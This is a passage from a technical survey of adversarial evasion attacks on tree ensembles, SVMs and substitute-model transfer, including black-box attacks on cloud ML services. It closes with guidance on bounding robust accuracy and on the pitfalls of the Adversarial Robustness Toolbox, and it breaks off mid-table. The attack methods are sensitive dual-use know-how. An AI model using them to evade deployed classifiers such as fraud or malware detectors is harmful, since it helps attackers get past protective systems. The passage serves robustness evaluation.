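The attack finds the best single-feature change without running the whole ensemble on every possible change, which would be slow. In each tree, it follows every path the input could take with at most one feature changed, dropping a path once it would require changing a second feature. Each leaf it reaches gives a feature, a range of values for that feature and a change in score. The attack then adds up the score changes over all the trees to find the best change.

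The search takes time proportional to |f| log |f|, where |f| is the total size of the model. This is faster than brute force by at most a factor of roughly the number of trees, which is still a lot for an ensemble of 1,000 trees, although Kantchelian and colleagues call the improvement exponential.

On the toy forest, the best single change raises x₁ above 0.6 and lifts the score from −3 to +1, so the attack finds the exact L0 minimum in one step. Like Square Attack, it can get stuck where two features have to change together, because no single change improves the score.

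The speed made it practical to attack a model during training. In each of 1,000 boosting rounds, Kantchelian and colleagues changed up to 28 pixels in each of 11,876 images of 2s and 6s, and added the results to the training data with their correct labels. Fooling the final model took more changed pixels than fooling any other model they tested, and its error on unchanged images was slightly lower than the ordinary boosted model's (0.20% against 0.25%). But the minimum changes needed to fool it were significantly smaller than for the ordinary boosted model under L1, L2 and L∞, which an evaluation using only L0 (the number of changed pixels) would have missed.

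### The region-based attack and Cube

Yang and colleagues extend the leaf-by-leaf method to any classifier whose output is constant within regions that have flat sides, including tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The exact version of their region-based attack finds the closest point in every region with a different label. For a large forest this is far too slow, so the approximate version searches only regions that contain training data:

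1. Find the training examples closest to the input that have a different label. For random forests, Yang and colleagues use 100.
2. Find the region that contains each example.
3. Compute the point in each region that is closest to the input, and keep the best.

Yang and colleagues argue that every point found this way must fool the model, because its region contains a training example with a different label. This is true only if the model classifies that example correctly. Forests misclassify some of their training data, so an implementation should also check the predicted label.

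On random forests, the approximate attack found a smaller average L∞ distance than the Opt attack on five of the nine data sets, found a larger one on three, and tied on one. The approximate attack's results depend on where the training data lie. On the toy forest, a training example at (0.9, 0.2) would lead to the point (0.6, 0.25), at an L2 distance of 0.15, while one at (0.55, 0.4) would lead to the exact minimum.

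The cube attack of Andriushchenko and Hein (Cube) needs only the classifier's scores. In each step, it leaves each feature unchanged with probability one half, and otherwise moves it up or down by 2ε. It then clips the result to the budget, so every feature ends up either at its original value or exactly ε away. The attack keeps the new point if it has a smaller margin. On the toy forest at ε = 0.06, Cube needs about seven steps on average to change the label.

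Cube can miss adversarial examples that lie well inside the budget, but Andriushchenko and Hein expected this to be rare for small budgets. On their robustly trained models, the error rate under Cube was close to the exact worst-case rate.

### The leaf-tuple attack

Zhang and colleagues combine the use of stored trees with a local search. They describe a point by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches in each tree. A tuple defines a box, and clipping gives the box's closest point to the input. The attack starts from a point with the wrong label and changes one tree's leaf at a time:

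1. Add random noise to the input until the label changes, then search along the line back to the input for a closer point that still has the wrong label.
2. List the tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree, and drop those that no input can reach.
3. Of the tuples that still give the wrong label, choose the one whose box is closest to the original input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such tuple is closer than the current one.

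The attack only has to test trees whose thresholds currently prevent the point from moving closer, because only those can lead to an improvement. On handwritten digits, it considered an average of 368 tuples per step and took about 159 steps. Because each candidate differs in one leaf, the attack can update the score without running the whole ensemble again. A step takes about as much work as one full prediction, compared with at least 100 predictions per step for HopSkipJump.

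Suppose the attack on the toy forest starts in the box containing (0.9, 0.9), where all three trees vote +1. The point in that box closest to the original input is (0.6, 0.3), at an L2 distance of 0.158. Changing tree 2's vote gives a box where the first coordinate is between 0.5 and 0.6, and its closest point is (0.5, 0.3). The forest still misclassifies this point, and the distance is now 0.071, which is the exact minimum.

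Starting from (0.9, 0.2), the attack gets stuck in the same local minimum as HopSkipJump. Trees 1 and 2 vote +1, tree 3 votes −1, and the closest point with these votes is (0.6, 0.25), at a distance of 0.15. Changing tree 2's vote restores the original label, and changing tree 3's increases the distance to 0.158. No input can change tree 1's vote alone. To reach the global minimum, the attack would have to change the votes of trees 2 and 3 together.

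Zhang and colleagues use 20 random starts to reduce this risk. With their noise distribution, about 59% of the starts that change the toy forest's label lead to the trap, but all 20 would lead there only about once in 40,000 runs. When the search stops, the attack also tries up to 300 small random changes and continues if one gives a closer adversarial example.

Letting the attack move next to any leaf in any tree would give slightly better results but take much longer. On digits, that version found adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of 0.081 in 2.37 seconds, compared with 0.108 in 0.105 seconds for the leaf-tuple attack without its random changes.

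The attack often stops well short of the exact solution. On HIGGS, a large physics data set, the attack's solution and the exact one used different leaves in a median of 23 of the 300 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changing the leaves used in up to eight trees at once would reach the exact minimum for about half the inputs.

### The 2020 comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on boosted trees, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the average L∞ distance for up to 500 test inputs.

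| Data set | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Region-based | Cube | Leaf-tuple | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| Diabetes | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.480 | 0.277 | 0.963 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| ijcnn | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Digits, all ten (MNIST) | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.983 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
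| Clothing images | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.607 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| Web spam | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Forest cover | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| HIGGS | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The leaf-tuple attack came closest to the exact distance on every data set. On MNIST, its average distance was about twice the exact average, compared with 4 times for Cube and about 14 times for Sign-OPT. Because the solver was so slow, the exact averages for MNIST, clothing, forest cover and HIGGS come from only 50 inputs, and ratios based on them are approximate.

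The gap nearly closes on small data sets. The breast cancer model has ten features and four trees, and both label-only attacks came within about 16% of the exact distance. The distance Cube found was more than twice the exact one.

The region-based attack failed almost completely on MNIST, where its perturbation of 0.983 is nearly the full range of a pixel. With 784 features and hundreds of trees, the region around a training image is probably so small that the point in it closest to the attacked image is almost the same as the training image.

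Label-only attacks did even worse under L2. On MNIST, the exact distance averaged 0.043 and the leaf-tuple attack found 0.072, but Sign-OPT found 1.20 and HopSkipJump 1.45, about 28 and 34 times the exact distance. Under L∞, by contrast, HopSkipJump came closer than Sign-OPT.

The leaf-tuple attack was also fast. These are average times per input for the L∞ attacks:

| Attack | Breast cancer | MNIST | HIGGS |
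|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.308 s | 3.70 s | 0.465 s |
| HopSkipJump | 0.070 s | 28.7 s | 0.157 s |
| Region-based | 0.0008 s | 4.11 s | 55.3 s |
| Cube | 0.230 s | 4.42 s | 0.862 s |
| Leaf-tuple | 0.001 s | 0.237 s | 0.036 s |
| Exact | 0.013 s | 375 s | 52 min |

HopSkipJump's time on MNIST is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues note that it fluctuated, and they give 1.8 seconds elsewhere in the same paper. The comparison favours Cube and the leaf-tuple attack, which each had 20 starting points, over the label-only attacks, which each had one.

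On random forests, the leaf-tuple attack found nearly minimal perturbations. Over 100 inputs per data set, its average L2 distance was at most 7% above the minimum, and its average L∞ distance was at most 17% above. On MNIST, the average L∞ distance was 0.017 for Cube, 0.010 for leaf-tuple and 0.009 for the exact method. Zhang and colleagues did not run HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT on forests, so their results don't show how far label-only attacks exceed the minimum there.

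The exact solver was also much faster on these forests than on boosted trees, taking 21 seconds per MNIST input instead of 375. That may not hold for forests in general, because these were limited to a depth of 8 and the MNIST forest was only 90.7% accurate.

### A weak attack can hide an improvement

Evaluators usually worry that a weak attack will make a defence look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues' results contain the opposite case. They also attacked boosted trees from a robust training method, which chooses each split according to its worst-case loss when inputs can shift slightly. The average L∞ distances on MNIST were:

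| Attack | Ordinary training | Robust training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6-fold |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3-fold |
| Region-based | 0.983 | 0.690 | 0.7-fold |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3-fold |
| Leaf-tuple | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10-fold |
| Exact | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19-fold |

Robust training made the exact distance about 19 times as large, but measuring it with HopSkipJump would have shown only a 3.3-fold increase. With the region-based attack, the defence would have appeared to make the model less robust. HopSkipJump overstated the robustness of both models, but the overstatement was much larger for the ordinary one. This is probably because ordinary boosted trees have small pockets of wrong labels close to the input, which weak attacks miss. If robust training removes those pockets, the remaining boundary is easier to find.

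The sample sizes differ between the two models, but this doesn't explain the result. The attacks used 500 inputs for the ordinary model and 5,000 for the robust one, while the exact solver used 50 for the ordinary model and at least 500 for the robust one. Zhang and colleagues also report the robust model's exact distance on 50 inputs, which was 0.278, a 20-fold increase over the ordinary model.

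The same problem affects more recent work. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on network traffic with extra examples from Square Attack, equal to 25% of the training set. The robustness index rose by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump. They take the gains under all three attacks as evidence that the decision boundary really improved, which is plausible. But all three are black-box attacks and none gives the exact distance, so the true gain could be smaller or much larger.

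Andriushchenko and Hein used stronger tools to check training on adversarial examples. On images of 1s and 5s at ε = 0.3, boosted trees of depth 8 trained on examples from the Cube attack had a worst-case error of 10.5%, compared with 1.2% for trees trained to minimise a proven bound on the worst-case loss.

### Attacking thousands of inputs

An evaluation usually attacks many inputs on the same model. Cascioli and colleagues found that the adversarial examples for one ensemble tend to change the same few features. On the digits and web spam datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

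Their method uses the first few hundred inputs to find these features, then holds all other features fixed. This removes every branch that the fixed values cannot reach, which makes the search much smaller. They applied it to the mixed-integer program and to Veritas, a faster approximate attack. Veritas builds a graph of leaves that can be active together and searches it for the combination that gives the most confident wrong answer within a fixed budget.

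Any adversarial example for the reduced ensemble also fools the full one, but the full ensemble may still be vulnerable if the reduced search finds nothing. On the toy forest, tree 3 always votes −1 when x₂ is fixed at 0.25. At ε = 0.06, the best score is then −1, so the search finds no adversarial example, although (0.51, 0.31) is one.

The reduced search failed to find an adversarial example where the full search found one on an average of 6.4% of all inputs, and on at most 11.8% in any experiment. Robust accuracy based on the reduced search alone would therefore be too high. Cascioli and colleagues' mixed version runs the full search whenever the reduced one fails, so it misses nothing that the full search would find.

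Across ten data sets, the reduced search was 1.6 to 36 times as fast as the full one. The mixed version was up to 7.2 times as fast but sometimes saved no time. Random forests were harder to attack than XGBoost in these tests. On six of the ten data sets, the exact solver reached its six-hour limit before attacking all 10,000 inputs on the forest. Forests were not harder in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, which may be because Cascioli and colleagues tuned the size of each ensemble to the data.

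### Lower bounds from verification

An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distance to an adversarial example, while verification methods for trees give a lower bound, within which none can exist.

The simplest lower bound, from Andriushchenko and Hein, treats each tree separately. It finds the worst leaf that the input can reach in each tree within a given budget, then adds up the values of those leaves. If the total still gives the correct label, no attack within the budget can succeed. If not, the result is inconclusive, because reaching all the worst leaves at once may require contradictory changes or exceed the budget.

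The toy forest shows the second problem. With an L2 budget of 0.06, a change of 0.05 to x₁ is enough for tree 1 to vote +1, and a change of 0.05 to x₂ is enough for tree 3 to do the same. The bound counts both votes, so it cannot rule out an attack. But making both changes requires an L2 distance of 0.071, so no attack within the budget can succeed.

This bound took 4.6 seconds to compute for the digit model that took the exact solver 5.5 days. It showed that at most 15.8% of the test images were misclassified or could be successfully attacked at ε = 0.3, and the exact figure was 12.5%. Andriushchenko and Hein had trained the model to keep the bound low, so the bound may be looser on ordinary ensembles.

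Zhang and colleagues list lower bounds from two more elaborate methods next to their own results. For boosted trees on MNIST, the average distances were:

| Norm and training | Lower bound | Exact | Leaf-tuple attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| L∞, robust | 0.255 | 0.278 | 0.298 |
| L2, ordinary | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| L2, robust | 0.273 | 0.701 | 0.996 |

The exact distance lies between the two bounds, which can be computed without a slow solver. The lower bound for the ordinary model under L∞ took 9.4 seconds per input. Under L∞, the bounds alone show that robust training helped, since the robust model's lower bound of 0.255 is far above the ordinary model's upper bound of 0.029. The gap between the bounds is much wider under L2.

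Some newer verification methods measure how often a property fails, not only whether it can fail. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) presents BoxQTE, which does this for robustness and fairness across the whole input space. It uses the fact that a tree ensemble, unlike a neural network, divides this space into a finite number of boxes.

Exact searches sometimes show that tree ensembles are robust. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* used Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program to confirm the robustness of its intrusion detectors. The result surprised the researchers, who knew that dedicated attacks had evaded other ensembles, and it doesn't explain why these detectors withstood attack.

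## Transfer attacks between classifier families

An attacker who cannot read a random forest's stored trees can still use FGSM or PGD through a transfer attack. The attacker runs them on a substitute model that has gradients, such as a neural network or logistic regression, then tries the resulting examples on the forest, which only has to return labels.

Suppose the attacker's substitute for the toy forest is a logistic regression that predicts +1 when 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.3. The regression's score rises with both features, so FGSM at ε = 0.06 moves the input (0.45, 0.25) to (0.51, 0.31). Both the substitute and the forest misclassify this point.

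A second substitute predicts +1 whenever x₁ exceeds 0.5. If both features vary uniformly between 0 and 1, it agrees with the forest on 97% of inputs, compared with 86.5% for the first substitute. But it does not use x₂, so FGSM changes only x₁ and moves the input to (0.51, 0.25), where only tree 1 changes its vote and the forest keeps its label. Transfer depends on the direction of the substitute's gradient near the input, which overall agreement indicates only roughly.

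### Training a substitute on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, describe a way to train a substitute with few queries:

1. Collect a small set of realistic inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of every input in the set.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. Make one new input from each existing one and add it to the set.
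5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then train the substitute a final time.

Step 4 uses the substitute's own derivatives:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

Here c is the label the target gave x, F_c is the substitute's output for that class, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The aim is to query the target where the substitute's output changes quickly. When the researchers queried the target on Gaussian noise instead, their substitutes failed to learn.

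When λ is positive, each step raises the substitute's score for the current label, so it tends to move the input away from the decision boundary that the attacker wants to copy. This could explain why reversing the sign of λ every few rounds produces more accurate copies, but Papernot and colleagues suggest that the reversal helps because repeated steps in one direction push inputs out of the valid range, where clipping distorts them.

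"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested this attack, which trains a substitute model on the target's labels, against a digit classifier. The researchers had trained the classifier through MetaMind, an online service that hid the model from them. A substitute that started from 150 test images reached only 81.2% accuracy, but the target misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on it at ε = 0.3. Another substitute started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. It reached 67.0% accuracy, and the target misclassified 78.72% of the examples made on it.

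The same paper concludes, from three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier, that a substitute's accuracy is not strongly correlated with transfer. But in its digit results, the correlation was about 0.88 across nine substitute architectures, with accuracy ranging from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76%. A more accurate substitute is therefore probably worth having, even though accuracy doesn't guarantee transfer.

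### The 2016 experiment across families

*Transferability in Machine Learning*, which introduced the SVM and tree attacks, also tested transfer between families. Papernot and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the same 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and used each model to make adversarial examples. The test corresponds to an attacker who has the target's training data, because they did not train substitutes on labels from a target.

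| Model | How the examples were made | Average L1 change |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 11.5% |
| Logistic regression | FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 11.5% |
| Linear SVM | Step of length 5 against the weight vector | 11.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | FGSM, ε = 0.25, on a smoothed version | About 11.5% |
| Decision tree | Path-changing attack | 1.05% |

A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training image, so it gives no gradient. The smoothed version averages the labels of all training images, using weights that fall quickly with distance. A sixth model, an ensemble, took a vote among the other five. It served only as a target, because the researchers had no attack designed for it.

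| Examples made on | Target | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Linear SVM | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Ensemble | 44.14% |
| All five models | Decision tree | 47.20–89.29% |
| All five models | Neural network | 0.82–38.27% |

The decision tree was the most vulnerable target and the neural network the least. Nearest neighbour also resisted most adversarial examples crafted on other families. The full matrix includes examples tested on the same model they were crafted on, so the highest value in a range is not necessarily a transfer result.

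Adversarial examples made on the decision tree can't be compared fairly with the others, because their inputs were changed much less, and that smaller change alone may explain a low transfer rate.

This also makes a second experiment harder to interpret, in which Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. At least 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions and at least 49% between neural networks, but fewer transferred from one tree to another, one SVM to another, or one nearest-neighbour model to another. Papernot and colleagues suggest that examples may transfer less between trees because trees are non-differentiable. A simpler explanation is that an example only just past one tree's thresholds often doesn't cross another's.

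### The missing noise control

An ε of 0.25 lets every pixel change by a quarter of its range. Papernot and colleagues report no control in which each pixel changes by the same amount in a random direction, so their results do not show that the substitute's gradient matters.

Random noise should hardly affect a linear model. With 784 weights of equal size m, FGSM shifts the score by 0.25 × 784m = 196m. If the signs of the perturbation are random, the changes to the score mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.25 × √784 × m = 7m, 28 times smaller. The linear SVM's 91.43% is therefore good evidence that logistic regression and the SVM share vulnerable directions.

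Each test in a decision tree uses a single pixel, so random changes to different pixels don't cancel out. Suppose an image's path includes three tests on different pixels, and each result would flip if its pixel changed by 0.25 in one direction but not the other. Noise that randomly raises or lowers each pixel by 0.25 would then leave the image on its path only one time in eight. A different leaf may still give the right label, but a tree could plausibly misclassify many noisy images. Some of the tree's 87.42% error may come from noise, and some from mistakes it already made on unchanged images.

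Attacks can also transfer to classifiers that don't take pixels directly as input. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) generated FGSM and PGD examples on an image network and tested them on models whose only input was a summary of the edges in each image, including SVMs and a decision tree. These models lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy.

### Copying each family, and the attacks on Amazon and Google

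Papernot and colleagues also used the substitute-training loop to copy each of the five models. They started with 100 test images and ran nine rounds of augmentation. The table gives the share of test images on which the substitute and the target agreed.

| Target | Network substitute, fixed λ | Network substitute, alternating λ | Logistic regression substitute, alternating λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 69.20% |
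| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 84.01% |
| Linear SVM | 79.68% | 83.79% | 82.19% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.83% | 85.67% | 71.02% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 34.14% |

The decision tree was by far the hardest model to copy but the easiest to fool in the transfer matrix, as would be expected if much of its error came from the size of the perturbation rather than its direction. An SVM substitute matched 79.80% of another SVM's labels but only about 12% of those from the neural network or logistic regression, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

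The set of inputs doubles in each round, so starting with 100 images and running ten rounds would require 102,400 queries. To avoid this, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for three rounds and then extended only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round, which cut the total to 3,600.

They then trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services and attacked these classifiers using only their output labels. The table shows how often each service misclassified FGSM examples at ε = 0.3.

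| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The 800 queries cover the whole attack, whereas HopSkipJump can use thousands for a single image. Once the attacker has the substitute, making another adversarial example takes no further queries.

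However, Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, according to the company's documentation. The 96.19% therefore measures transfer within one family, the one where transfer was strongest. Google did not disclose its method, so the results against its model can't establish transfer between families either. Both services also misclassified about 8% of unchanged images.

Papernot and colleagues tried to defend the Google model by adding the adversarial examples to its training data. Adversarial examples made with a new substitute then fooled the retrained model 94.2% of the time after three rounds and every time after six.

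### Neural networks against tree ensembles

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, trained a small neural network on the labels that a random forest malware detector assigned to files. The detector used 30 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The forest misclassified up to 52.9% of the FGSM examples made on the network, at ε = 0.15, and up to 45.2% of the PGD examples, at ε = 0.20. Both rates include the 11.8% of files that the forest misclassified without an attack, so FGSM added about 41 percentage points.

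Alevcan and colleagues argue that PGD transfers less well because it fits the substitute model too closely. Part of the difference is that PGD's changes were about 21% shorter in L2 length at the same ε. Comparing changes of similar length reduces FGSM's lead to about 3 points in the middle of the range, but the lead is still nearly 8 points at the top.

Their figures also don't show that PGD fooled the substitute more often. They report a transfer score, defined as the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the substitute. Dividing the forest success rate by this score gives a success rate of about 66% on the substitute for both attacks at every budget, even ε = 0.01. This is implausible and contradicts their statement that success on the substitute rose with the budget.

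A larger comparison suggests that a target's family is a poor guide to how exposed it is. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, made examples with eight attacks on one neural network and sent them to 14 other detectors of malicious network traffic. The published detection rates combine changed and unchanged malicious traffic, but the sizes of the two groups make it possible to separate them:

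| Detector | Share of changed traffic missed |
|---|---|
| The network used to make the examples | About 82% |
| Random forest | About 71% |
| XGBoost | About 52% |
| A second neural network | About 32% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | About 25% |

The examples fooled the random forest more than twice as often as they fooled the second neural network. Success rates also differed widely between the two boosted-tree models. The paper gives the average success rate without a defence as 0.41 in some places and 0.56 in others. The same calculation from the detection rates implies 0.56.

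Alatawi does not state a perturbation budget, so these figures show which detectors were more vulnerable to these examples, but not how small a change would fool them. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88. JSMA and the L∞ Carlini–Wagner attack transferred worst.

A transfer attack can also fail on the substitute model. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ran FGSM on a logistic regression that detects card fraud, then tested the successful examples on a random forest. The logistic regression's detection rate fell from 92% to 56% at ε = 2.2 and stayed there at larger budgets, although a larger FGSM step should always do more damage when the score is linear. The remaining inputs probably scored so high that their loss gradients rounded to zero, so FGSM never changed them and the attacker had no adversarial versions of them to transfer.

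### When transfer fails

If a transferred example stays within the perturbation budget and the target misclassifies it, it is as valid as an example from any other attack. A failed transfer is much weaker evidence about the target. The substitute may have a different boundary, its gradient may omit an important feature, or the attack may have stopped just after crossing the substitute's boundary but before reaching the target's.

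*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) contains the direct attack results needed to check this. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues made adversarial examples on seven neural networks, a random forest and XGBoost, using three tabular data sets, and tested every set of examples on every model. All the attacks had the same budget and had to keep feature values valid. The table shows the percentage of positive cases, such as phishing addresses, that the tree ensembles still classified correctly.

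| Data set | Target | No attack | Least effective network source | Most effective network source | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Random forest | 64.6 | 55.4 | 6.5 | 27.5 |
| Credit | XGBoost | 67.9 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 95.9 | 87.5 | 76.3 | 48.3 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 97.4 | 77.9 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Patient survival | Random forest | 49.3 | 47.2 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
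| Patient survival | XGBoost | 80.4 | 73.2 | 56.7 | 35.7 |

On the phishing data, a direct attack reduces XGBoost's robust accuracy to 16.3%. An evaluator who used only transfer attacks would overestimate it, reporting 77.9% with the least effective source network and 46.6% after trying all seven.

The evaluator could not have known in advance which network to use. TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, was the least effective source against both tree ensembles on the phishing data, but the most effective against the random forest on the patient data. Another tree ensemble isn't necessarily a better source, since on the patient data, examples from six of the seven networks worked better against XGBoost than examples from the random forest did.

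Existing explanations of transfer leave it uncertain whether an attack will succeed on another model. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that adversarial examples fill a space of about 25 dimensions around an input, and that larger spaces are more likely to overlap between models. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (Idika and Akturk, 2021) summarises a 2019 study that links transfer to the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the substitute's. Neither quantity is useful for a forest, whose gradient is zero. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites 2021 research that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a specific adversarial example will fool an unseen model.

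Direct attacks can also miss adversarial examples. On the credit data, adversarial examples generated against one of the networks reduced the random forest's robust accuracy to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under direct attack. The direct attack normally combines gradient steps with a genetic search, but only the search can run on a forest. Djilani and colleagues ran the search for 100 iterations, and it missed many adversarial examples that they had found using another model's gradients.

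## What a robustness evaluation can claim

Let m(x) be the minimum adversarial distance of an input x. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance d, then m(x) ≤ d. If it finds none within ε, m(x) could still be smaller than ε, because the attack may have missed one. A lower bound, m(x) > r, requires an exact method or a proof that no adversarial example exists within distance r.

The two kinds of bound give a range for robust accuracy over a whole test set. Suppose a model misclassifies 5 of 100 inputs without any attack. At a budget ε, an attack changes the model's predictions on 40 others, a verification method proves that 30 are safe, and 25 remain undecided. Robust accuracy is then between 30% and 55%. An evaluator who runs only the attack would report 55%, the highest value robust accuracy could have.

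A failed attack is weak evidence that an input is robust, provided the evaluator knows how often the attack succeeds on vulnerable inputs. Suppose an exact solver shows that 40 inputs in a sample are vulnerable, and the attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of them, or 75%. If the attack then succeeds on 36% of the full test set, about 48% of the inputs are probably vulnerable. But this correction applies only to the model it was measured on. HopSkipJump, for instance, overestimated the exact minimum distances to adversarial examples much more on ordinary boosted trees than on robustly trained ones.

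Comparing two models requires both bounds, because model A is provably more robust than model B at an input only if A's lower bound is above B's upper bound.

### Which attacks work on which families

In the table below, "undefined" means the model lacks something the algorithm requires. "No signal" means the attack runs but gets no information about where the boundary is. An "approximate" attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, which may be loose. An "exact" attack gives the minimum distance itself or the worst perturbation within a fixed budget.

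| Attack | Linear SVM | Kernel SVM | Neural network | Single tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD on the training loss | No signal where the hinge loss is zero | Same, and where the score is flat | Approximate | Undefined | Undefined |
| FGSM on the score | Exact (L∞) | Approximate | Approximate | Undefined | Undefined |
| DeepFool | Exact | Approximate | Approximate | Undefined | Undefined |
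| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | Exact if it converges | Approximate | Approximate | Undefined | Undefined |
| JSMA | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Undefined | Undefined |
| ZOO with narrow differences | Exact if it converges | Approximate | Approximate | No signal | Little or no signal |
| Square Attack | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate |
| Boundary attack, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate |
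| Transfer from a substitute | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate |
| Path-changing attack | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Approximate | Undefined |
| Search of every leaf | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Exact | Too slow |
| Leaf-tuple attack | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Exact | Approximate |
| Exact solver | Exact | Undefined | Exact for small ReLU networks | Exact | Exact if it finishes |

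The "exact" entries for gradient attacks on linear SVMs assume two classes and features with no limits on their values. Settings can also move an attack from one category to another. ZOO becomes approximate on trees if its finite differences are wide enough to cross split thresholds, and PGD has no signal on a network whose loss gradient rounds to zero.

### What the toolbox checks

In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, each attack specifies the type of model it accepts. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation gives these requirements:

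| The model must supply | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Loss gradients | Fast gradient method (FGSM and its L1 and L2 versions), Auto-PGD |
| Loss gradients and class-score gradients | DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner |
| Predictions only | Boundary attack, AutoAttack |
| A single scikit-learn decision tree | Path-changing attack |

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes how the library keeps its gradient methods in a separate interface. The software can therefore reject a gradient-based attack on a classifier that has no gradient method, but it doesn't detect when an existing method will return only zeros. FGSM on the toy SVM's hinge loss, for example, would fail without an error message.

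AutoAttack's requirement is also misleading. It allows any classifier, but the toolbox's default attacks are PGD, two versions of Auto-PGD, DeepFool and Square Attack, and all except Square Attack need gradients. Users can also supply their own list of attacks, so a report could describe a run of Square Attack alone as "AutoAttack".

Default settings can weaken a strong attack. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox recommends the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack as one of the primary tests of a defence. By default, though, its implementation tries ten values of c with ten iterations each, or 100 iterations in total, while Carlini and Wagner used 200,000. The implementation adjusts its step size during the run, which may make up some of the difference.

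The toolbox's ZOO demonstration has the opposite problem, because one of its settings makes the attack look more suitable for trees than it normally is. Despite its title, the notebook *Adversarial-Robustness-Toolbox for scikit-learn DecisionTreeClassifier* attacks a bagging classifier, which trains several trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. To compute finite differences, the notebook changes each feature by 0.2 on flower measurements and by 0.25 on handwritten digits, with features scaled to between 0 and 1, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.0001.

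Differences this wide can cross a tree's thresholds, as they did on the toy forest. The notebook gives no reason for the choice, and a reader who sees only "ZOO" in a results table can't tell which version the evaluator ran.

### A thesis that ran the toolbox's attacks

In the master's thesis *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Ca' Foscari University of Venice), Woldeyohannes (2022) tested 15 of the toolbox's evasion attacks on an SVM, a decision tree, a random forest and boosted trees. The test inputs were 100 handwritten digits and 1,500 records from a census data set used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The SVM had a polynomial kernel for the digits and an RBF kernel for the census data.

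The summary table uses the same symbol for attacks that don't work well and attacks that can't run on the model at all. For example, FGSM can't run on a random forest because the forest has no gradient, while NewtonFool, another gradient attack, ran on the SVM and failed, yet both get the same mark. A reader could easily conclude that forests resist FGSM.

For the digits, the untargeted results were:

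| Attack | SVM | Decision tree | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
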